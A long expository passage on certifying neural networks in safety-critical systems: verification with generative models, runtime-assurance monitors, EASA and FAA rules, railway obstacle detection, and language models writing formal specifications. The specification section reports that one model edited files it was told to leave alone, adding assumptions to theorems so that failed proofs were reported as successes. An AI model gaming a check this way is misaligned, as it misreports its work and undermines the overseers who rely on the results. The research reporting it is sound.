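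Another approach keeps the network and replaces only the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which learns to produce images that resemble its training data. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They joined the generator to a small taxiing network, so that a verifier could treat the pair as one network whose inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for everything else that can vary in the image. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of possible steering angles in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10° of the right direction, is near the centre after 16 seconds. The proof depends on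 data and on choices at each of these steps:

1. The 10,000 training images come from a flight simulator and show 200 metres of one runway.
2. Software reduces each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), this was one of the simplifications that made the proof feasible, and the originals were colour images of 200 by 360 pixels.
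3. The GAN learns to imitate these small images.
4. A simpler network learns to imitate the GAN, because the verification tool needs a simpler design.
5. The researchers cut the range of the two extra numbers by a fifth, because the generator often drew faulty images near the limits.

The theorem therefore covers every image that the last of these networks can produce within the reduced range. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This is a sensible check of steps 3 to 5, but it cannot show whether the simulator looks like a real runway. They left other weather and times of day for later work.

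### Results from 2026

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied the method to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. Earlier work with a GAN and grey images had left 3,868 cells undecided. With the same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

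Most of those failures were probably unavoidable. In the benchmark, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so from 30 m/s it needs at least 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from roughly 32% of the starting states, and the failures make up 35% of the cells.

For colour images, they replaced the GAN with a *world model*, here a small network that generates the image from the car's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. The guarantee then covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. They determined whether over 80% of the cells were safe, and nearly all the rest were not yet analysed. They used a simpler distance-estimation network than the benchmark's, which is more than twice as accurate. In ten hours, they could prove only 10 cells safe with the benchmark's network, compared with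 120 for the simpler one.

The images again come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their world model to a real camera. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this gap with a method that builds a model of perception from sample runs, proves a guarantee, and then checks whether the guarantee holds for data from the setting where the system will operate.

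### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance makes it unnecessary to prove anything about the learned component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, called *Simplex*, which has four parts: an unverified controller, a verified backup controller, a monitor that watches for danger, and a switch that gives control to the backup. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup can simply release the accelerator and brake fully.

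Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), full braking slows it by 8 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to act. The fallback then needs:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

The monitor must switch to the fallback if the obstacle is less than about 38 metres away, rather than 35, because it checks only ten times a second and the network might accelerate between checks. If the car's acceleration is at most 3 m/s², then after a tenth of a second it could be 2 metres further on and travelling at 20.3 m/s. At that speed the fallback needs 35.9 metres, which brings the total to about 38.

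The proof has the same form as the one for railway blocks. Suppose the fallback could stop the car in time at one check. The monitor leaves the network in control only if the fallback could still stop the car in time at the next check, whatever the network does in between. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the fallback, which stops the car. So the car never hits the obstacle, regardless of the network's size or behavior.

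That conclusion relies on several domain assumptions. The obstacle must not move, the brakes must act within half a second, and the road must be dry. On a wet road, where braking might slow the car by only 4 m/s², the monitor has to switch much earlier:

| Speed | Switching distance, dry road | Switching distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 38 m | 64 m |
| 30 m/s | 76 m | 133 m |

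If the engineers assumed a dry road and the road is wet, the monitor switches at 38 metres, as specified, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). The engineers could use the wet-road distances in all conditions, but then the fallback would often brake hard when there was no danger. The logic that locked the A320's reversers at Warsaw was also a simple check that worked as specified but relied on a false assumption.

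### What the monitor can see

The monitor also needs to know the distance to the obstacle. If its sensor may be wrong by 2 metres, the engineers can add 2 metres to the switching distance. But if the sensor doesn't detect the obstacle at all, no margin helps. The avionics company Collins Aerospace claims in its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) that a learned component "may still contain surprises" but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. This is true only of surprises that the monitor can detect with sensors that don't depend on the learned component.

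That condition is hard to meet when only a learned component can recognize the danger. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that "shall not collide with pedestrians, unless its velocity is zero". The car brakes in an emergency when its object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance, but the detector is a neural network. If it misses a pedestrian, the car does not make an emergency stop. A radar could measure distance independently, but it might not distinguish a pedestrian from a paper bag, in which case the car would brake for both.

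Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead calculate, while the car is driving, how far to trust the detector in the current fog, rain and light. This helps if the car can measure those conditions and the limits for them are right. They used a learning method to refine the limits from simulated drives, but the rules they print look wrong, though these may be errors in an illustration. Above about 57 km/h in heavy rain, the rules accept fog that cuts visibility below 2,615 metres and reject anything clearer, which anyone who has driven in fog could have noticed was backwards. In light rain at 60 km/h, one rule accepts the conditions and another rejects them, a contradiction that a consistency check would have found.

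### When no safe fallback exists

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of the car in the example, no monitor can prevent a collision by braking, because the car needs 35 metres to stop. Engineers can avoid some of these cases by making the car slow down near parked vehicles and in other places where pedestrians might appear.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a general definition of the states from which a fallback works. Let C be the set of states that satisfy the safety limits, such as an altitude above 5,000 feet. An aircraft diving steeply at 5,100 feet is in C, but it may have no way of staying there. The engineers therefore choose a smaller set C_b, such as steady level flight, in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. A state x is safe if:

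- the backup manoeuvre, started from x, stays within C for the next T seconds, and
- it ends in C_b.

For the car, C_b is standing still, although even that is not safe on a level crossing. Many systems have no equivalent. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and it can fly level safely only until it reaches a mountain or runs out of fuel.

A fallback can also keep a system safe but prevent it from doing its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors mainly prevent collisions and similar dangers, without checking whether a vehicle can still complete its task. A car that stops after ten metres and never moves again satisfies the braking requirement but, like the signalling program that never reserves a block, does nothing useful.

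### Runtime assurance in flight

Some aircraft already have such systems. Engineers developed automatic ground collision avoidance for fighters because pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler version, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. It mixes that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set, and leaves the commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from the edge. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot tried to break them.

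In these flights Guardrails supervised a pilot rather than a network, but its guarantee doesn't depend on where the commands come from, and a pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test. However, the limits concerned quantities that an aircraft already measures well, and the tests did not involve image recognition, where monitors are weakest. Other researchers have put monitors around networks, on a smaller scale. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone demonstration of a monitor that limits the position and speed commanded by neural controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of a neural network flying the VISTA.

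The standards body ASTM International has turned the design into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function is safe. It adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and fallback (which it calls the recovery function). These components must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, but the complex function doesn't need the evidence that DO-178C normally requires. Developers can also update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The appendices include examples with a machine-learning autopilot and a neural flight controller.

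The ASTM standard includes requirements for determining the safe boundaries and how much of the hazard the monitor covers. The hazard assessment is as important here as it was for the 737 MAX, because a hazard that nobody lists gets no monitor. The standard also allows a person to serve as the recovery function. The proof then needs an assumption about how quickly people notice a problem and react, and Boeing got that assumption wrong for the 737 MAX.

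## What evidence do regulators accept for learned components?

A monitor is not enough where only the network can recognize the danger, so regulators need evidence about the network itself. The simplest evidence would be a count of its failures in use. Suppose a component fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

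t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a catastrophic failure, λ is about one in a billion per hour, so t is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to log those hours. One failure during that time would raise the required total to 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the component would restart the count.

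Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, and they also showed that testing components separately doesn't save time overall. If two components each fail once in about 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testing each one separately would take only about 95,000 hours, but showing precisely enough that their failures are independent takes as long as testing the pair. Two networks trained on the same images would probably miss the same signs.

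In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if engineers know only that a component has run for t hours without failing in a shorter test, it has a roughly even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

The table applies the formula to the limits that aviation usually sets for each grade of failure.

| Effect of failure | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine |
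|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Developers of conventional software do not run such tests, because regulators set an assurance level instead of asking for a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from human mistakes. Nobody has shown that level A work produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The case for level A work is that reviewers can trace each requirement to the code, that proofs, where they exist, cover every input, and that Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths from coding errors in two decades of service.

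This argument does not apply to learned components. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that reviewers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, and that measuring how much of the code the tests exercise becomes pointless. The program that runs a network is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, so a single test can exercise all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which that measurement does not cover. The good service record does not support learned components either, because it comes from code that people wrote.

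### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to apply the same discipline to training that DO-178C requires for coding. It calls this *learning assurance*, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements, handles new inputs and tolerates disturbances. EASA developed the approach partly with the company Daedalean. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the two had investigated every step of the approach by May 2021.

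Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For Pai's detector of No Entry signs, the work might go like this:

1. System engineers derive a requirement from the safety assessment, such as a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, and declare the operational design domain.
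2. The team decides what data it needs (which airports, what light, how accurate the labels must be) and checks its images against those decisions.
3. It trains the network, and records which data and settings produced each version.
4. It measures the chosen version on images that played no part in training.
5. Programmers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
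6. Testers check the component, and then the system around it.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the examples that help them choose between versions in step 3. Validating a requirement is a separate task in steps 1 and 2, when somebody judges whether the miss rate and the declared conditions are the right ones. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests questions for applicants that reflect this distinction: what the system should *not* be used for, how developers selected and labelled the data, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. EASA also concedes that requirements may not fully describe what a learned component does.

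For step 4, one of EASA's objectives calls for a numerical *generalization bound*, a limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the ones it has seen. The simplest such bound shows why this is hard. Let n be the number of training images and N the number of different networks that training could have produced. With probability 1 − δ:

error on new images ≤ error on training images + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

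A network the size of those for ACAS Xu has about 13,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln N is 13,000 × 32 × ln 2, or roughly 288,000. With 26,393 images, the number in Pai's example, and δ = 0.001, the square root is about 2.3. The bound then limits the error rate to at most 230 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 0.012 would take about a billion images.

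A separate test set needs far fewer images. The network is fixed before anyone tries it on them, so N is 1, and about 24,000 images are enough for the same margin. Researchers have sharper bounds for training data than the one used here, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing. However, both calculations assume that the images seen in use come from the same distribution as the data, so neither bound applies if the airport repaints its signs.

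EASA also asks for robustness to noise, small disturbances and unusual conditions, which formal proof could help to show. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. They reported in 2023 that formal methods can check a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, but that the tools did not yet scale to networks with many inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis of networks as one of several methods under exploration for meeting EASA's objectives. EASA does not require it from every applicant. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific regulators lists robustness tests, monitoring and version control among the evidence EASA wants, and does not mention proof.

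### How far the European rules have come

The March 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper is not yet binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that share tasks with them (Level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the assurance levels A to D. A Level 1 system could still need assurance level A if following its bad advice would cause a pilot to crash.

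On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA hopes the rules will later support the use of AI in other parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the subjects of the guidance. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

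In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, where the human may be absent during operation. It is unclear from the announcement whether the new issue gives formal methods a larger role. Another regulator, the UK CAA, refers to the first issue in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*.

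Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first consider learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers train them on labelled examples before installation. Developers also may not claim a lower assurance level just because the network is one part of a larger system. The ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft is more permissive, since developers can meet most of the burden of proof with a verified monitor. EASA's wording does not settle whether such a monitor counts as more than "one part of a larger system".

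### ED-324, the draft standard

ED-324, known as ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019, which documented the shortcomings of existing standards before it began drafting this one. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication and mention about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication now planned for 31 December 2026 and supporting documents for June 2027.

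The scope could therefore still change. In the draft that the slides describe, the first issue covers aircraft and air traffic control, but only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment assigns level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

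The committee justifies this limit by the novelty of the technology, but the limit is also consistent with the arithmetic at the start of this section. A hundred realistic simulators could run the 300,000 hours for level C in four months, but they would need 34 years for level B.

The draft centers on the *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as a whole. This boundary is sensible because whoever checks the constituent must also check how its inputs are rescaled. A mistake there can mean that a property proved for the network doesn't hold for the constituent.

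The draft also includes validation, which DO-178C leaves to others. Developers must ensure that the requirements for the constituent are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose. Once the model is trained, existing standards apply to the software and hardware that run it. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that checking these items individually cannot show that the installed model still behaves like the trained one, so developers must compare the two after integration. Rounding differences are one reason they might not match.

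The committee's reasoning is less convincing where its slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", because Pai's sign detector could meet its threshold and still miss every sign at night.

### The cruise-level network

The United States has taken the opposite order, handling applications first and leaving general rules for later. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing procedures unless they are clearly inadequate, and to begin with non-critical functions. If a design raises a question that no rule answers, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an *issue paper*, which records what evidence the FAA will accept in that case.

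Collins Aerospace went through this process with a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Collins chose this function because its failure counts as minor, which puts it at level D. Bad advice would waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its intended use, its operational design domain, its data and its training, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

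Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel learning algorithms can be certified under existing procedures. One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, and they describe an agreement about the evidence, not the service record of a certified product. The case was easy partly because of the low level and partly because the old algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any flight. That gave Collins something close to a complete specification and as many correct examples as it wanted, but no such algorithm exists for detecting pedestrians.

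Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof among the evidence. The bearing network in ForMuLA was a different Collins product. A proof might well have been feasible, because the cruise-level network is compact and verifiers can now check properties of the ACAS Xu networks in seconds. One useful property to prove would be that the network never recommends an altitude higher than the aircraft can reach at its present weight. At level D, though, a few thousand hours of testing are a reasonable substitute for a proof.

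### Judging the process or the model

The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model, and too little on the model they end up with. It wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of each trained model and to show that the installed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
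- behaviour, inside and outside the operational design domain
- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in the results
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Process evidence works for ordinary software because a reviewer can read what each step produces, down to the line of code. A reviewer cannot read the result of training in the same way. Two teams can follow the same process with the same data, start from different random weights, and get networks that fail on different images. Process records do not show which network is better, but measurements might.

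Measurements are only as good as the test data, and the quality of the data depends mostly on process. For example, the data include signs at night only if someone thought to photograph them. The FAA's terms could obscure poor performance in such conditions. It defines "intended behaviour" as the output for inputs inside the operational design domain, and "unintended behaviour" as the output for inputs outside it. If night is inside the domain, a network that misses every sign at night is showing intended behaviour, and only error figures calculated for night alone could reveal the problem.

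The regulators may disagree less than it sounds, since EASA also prefers developers to rely as little as possible on their training tools and to concentrate on the frozen model. But if the two end up requiring different things, manufacturers will have to certify everything twice. *Finding Common Ground* argues that the cost would probably rule out machine learning in aircraft altogether, though its writers all work for companies that would pay it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, also recommends new standards written specifically for AI.

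### Replacing the train driver's eyes

In rail, engineers can keep learned components out of the signalling. Conventional software, sometimes backed by a proof, still decides which train may enter which block. But a driverless train on an open line has nobody watching the track ahead for a person or a fallen tree. From 2022, the German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on a safety argument for learned obstacle detection on regional trains.

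The requirement is unusual because human drivers often cannot meet it. A train travelling at 160 km/h and slowing by 0.7 m/s² needs 1.4 kilometres to stop, farther than a driver can usually see a person on the track. No detector will prevent every collision. European railway rules let a company justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one that people already accept, so a natural test is whether the detector does at least as well as a driver.

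That makes the required sample size manageable. If the comparison allows the detector to miss one obstacle in 1,000, then 3,000 independent encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence that it meets that limit. But people on the track are rare, so most of those encounters would have to be staged or simulated. The evidence then depends on how closely they resemble real encounters, for example whether an actor in a high-visibility vest is a good enough substitute for a child chasing a ball.

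In 2022 Jan Peleska, Anne Haxthausen and Thierry Lecomte examined which functions of a driverless train engineers could certify under existing railway standards. They found that those standards were not enough for functions based on AI. As a thought experiment, they designed a train controller and evaluated it against UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles. They concluded that freight and metro trains with this design could be certified that way.

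### Structured safety arguments

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a written argument that breaks the claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. It does not prescribe a design, a failure rate or a number of test kilometres. The standard lists many topics the argument should cover and calls for an independent assessor. It also calls for developers to keep measuring after the vehicle is in service, to check whether their claims were true.

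AMLAS, a method the University of York published in 2021, does the same for a single learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage comes with a template for the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the committee behind ED-324 drew on both documents.

For the sign detector, the top claim might be that it misses a sign in no more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A supporting claim would be that the test images represent the conditions in which aircraft taxi. Once this claim is written down, an assessor can ask how many images show wet paint at night. ClearSy's book of assumptions for the Flushing line worked the same way, except that a machine had checked the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion. In a safety case, people check that reasoning, and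 the steps are often matters of judgement.

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. A template would not have corrected that attitude, but an assessor trying to refute the argument might have.

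### Proof, statistics and process

Certification evidence for a learned component must support several claims. The table sorts these claims by the strongest kind of evidence developers can realistically offer.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A verified fallback can always stop the car in time | Proof from assumptions about brakes, road and sensors | Proof |
| A small network never gives a forbidden output in a stated range of inputs | A verifier | Proof |
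| A large image network tolerates noise | Tests, with proofs around some images | Mostly statistics |
| The average error rate is below a limit | Independent test data | Statistics |
| The installed network matches the trained one | Comparison on many inputs, or a bound on rounding | Statistics or proof |
| The labels are right | Checks by people | Process |
| The data represent the conditions in use | Data requirements, review, monitoring in service | Process and statistics |
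| The operational design domain omits nothing important | Expert judgement | Process |

Statistical claims about a learned component depend on claims about the process used to develop it. An error rate measured on 26,000 images is weak evidence if the labels are wrong or if the developers overlooked night conditions. Regulators of conventional avionics also rely mostly on evidence about process, but that process produces code that a second engineer can read and dispute. For a learned component, the second engineer can instead question the data and repeat the measurements. This is enough to bound the failure rate at one in a thousand hours or, with many simulators, perhaps one in a hundred thousand.

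## Can language models turn requirements into correct specifications?

Regulators ask how developers trained a network because nobody can interpret its weights. When a language model writes ordinary source code, however, a verifier can check that code against a formal specification, just as it can check code written by a person. A proof assistant likewise rejects a faulty proof whether a person or a model wrote it. Neither tool can check whether the specification matches what people wanted, so as models write more of the code and proofs, the work left to people is increasingly checking the specification.

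Programmers used to do some of that checking without being asked, as Heimdahl observed of the flight guidance system. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes developers who now accept generated code with little or no review, which removes this safeguard. He proposes that models also help write the specification. In *autoformalization*, a language model translates ordinary language into a formal statement. NASA's FRET also turns English into formulas, but only if the sentence fits its slots, whereas a language model will translate any sentence, including an ambiguous one.

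### From a sentence to a formula

Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Suppose a model writes two candidate specifications. Let x be the input list, y the output list, and c(v, L) the number of times the value v occurs in a list L. For every integer v:

- **Reading A:** c(v, y) = 1 if c(v, x) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reading B:** c(v, y) = 1 if c(v, x) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

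Reading A keeps one copy of every value, while reading B drops every value that occurs more than once. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], A requires 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B requires only 1, 3 and 4.

A tool first checks that each candidate formula is well formed and permits some output for every input. Both pass. The tool then tests them on any examples the user has supplied. If the only example is that [5, 3] should stay [5, 3], both pass again, because the readings differ only when a value repeats. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints, can look for a case that one candidate permits and the other forbids. It might return the input [2, 2], for which A requires [2] and B requires an empty list. The user can then choose between these two outputs without reading either formula.

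*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this comparison to safety-critical requirements. Its system, VERIMED, formalizes each requirement several times independently and treats persistent disagreement between the results as a sign that the wording is ambiguous. The solver's example then guides the rewording. VERIMED also looks for requirements that contradict each other and for triggers that can never occur. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) starts a step earlier. Its pipeline extracts individual requirements from prose and sets aside those it cannot check with its model of the system.

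TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to build, generates several programs, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks the developer during programming whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people are much better at judging an example than a whole program.

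Choosing the right reading does not guarantee a good formula. Lahiri gives a specification for reading B with two conditions: every value in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every value that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this accepts [1, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], as intended. But it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], even though the output is supposed to have no duplicates.

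Lahiri's own method, proposed in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), could catch this omission. It tests a specification on a set of examples before anyone writes the program. The specification is *sound* on those examples if it accepts every correct output, and *complete* if it rejects altered versions of those outputs. Changing the output [1, 3, 4] to [1, 1, 3, 4] would expose the missing condition, but changing it to [1, 3, 5] would not.

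### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers now use similar tests to score models. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Each task has a reference specification written or checked by people, and typically five correct examples and twelve incorrect ones. The benchmark scores a model's specification by trying to prove that it matches the reference and by testing it on these examples. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but a successful proof for only 4.9%.

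*CLEVER* (2025) uses a stricter test with 161 problems. The model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed every step for one problem.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three newer models that could use Lean's tools and revise their work. They counted a specification as valid if the model judged it a reasonable reading of the problem when it later tried to prove equivalence. The table shows how many problems each model solved in at least one of two attempts.

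| Model | Valid specification, of 161 | Proved equivalent to the reference, of 161 | Proved equivalent, of the 80 with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 44 |

Much of the difference between the first two columns comes from problems in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings after reviewing them. In another 13 cases, the description had a reasonable interpretation that differed from the reference specification.

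The figure of 158 is less reliable than the 80 because it depends on Claude's judgement of its own specifications, which the researchers inspected but no outsider reviewed entry by entry. Attempts to prove programs correct against those specifications sometimes revealed defects that the earlier comparison had missed.

The results still show a large change in a year. Claude and GPT-5.4 each proved programs correct for about 90% of the problems whose reference specifications were sound, so writing proofs for small functions is no longer the main obstacle. Even specialists building a benchmark found it hard to get the reference specifications right. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), benchmark builders often validate their reference specifications only informally.

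### Correct proofs of wrong statements

In 21 of CLEVER's flawed references, the writers had misinterpreted the description of the problem. Among errors in the use of Lean, the most common was to write "and" for "if ... then". Suppose a function should return a list of length n whenever n is at least 0. The correct form is:

n ≥ 0 → length(y) = n

With ∧ in place of the arrow, the formula also requires n to be at least 0. No program can make that true when the input is −1, so no program meets the specification. Fifteen references had this type of mistake, and twelve more were missing brackets, which changed their meaning.

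A faulty reference of this kind at least makes the proof fail, whereas one that is too weak may let it succeed. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed references respectively. Lean correctly accepted these proofs, because each program met the stated specification.

The test for equivalence also has a gap. It checks whether the same programs satisfy both specifications, so two specifications that no program satisfies count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes until the researchers added an automatic check. De Millo and colleagues had worried about engineers who change the specification to fit the program,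 and a model told to finish a proof can do the same thing much faster.

People who know the notation also miss weak specifications. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every value in the result to occur in both arrays and no value to occur twice in the result. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automated testing showed that the specification also needed to require every value that occurs in both arrays to be in the result.

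Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied the specifications that models write when given both the requirement and a program that may be wrong. They had GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro write specifications for 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed, for two reasons. A *weak* specification leaves out whatever would expose the bug, and a *misled* one describes what the program does instead of what it is required to do.

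Suppose the user wants reading B but the program keeps one copy of each value. The specification "every output value occurs in the input" is weak, while a specification of reading A is misled. Wang and colleagues separated weak specifications from misled ones automatically by running up to 40 contest tests on each program and checking the specification at run time. This is approximate because 40 tests can miss a difference. More elaborate prompting, including a method that starts from the requirement alone, did not fully prevent either problem. Reasoning about the program in ordinary language, without producing a proof, was better at predicting whether the program met the requirement.

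### Translating the formula back into English

If a model tends to follow a program it has seen, it may also read a requirement it has seen into a formula that doesn't express it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two models. One translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that translation with the requirement without seeing the formal statement.

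In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array with n elements. The specification sets the result equal to positions 0 to n − 2 of the original array. The first model describes the result as all elements except the last, and the second flags the conflict with "front".

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Some pairs are wrong because one side was altered. In others, the formal statement was rewritten without changing its meaning, so a model can't score well just by detecting edits. All 182 faulty pairs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, still pass verification.

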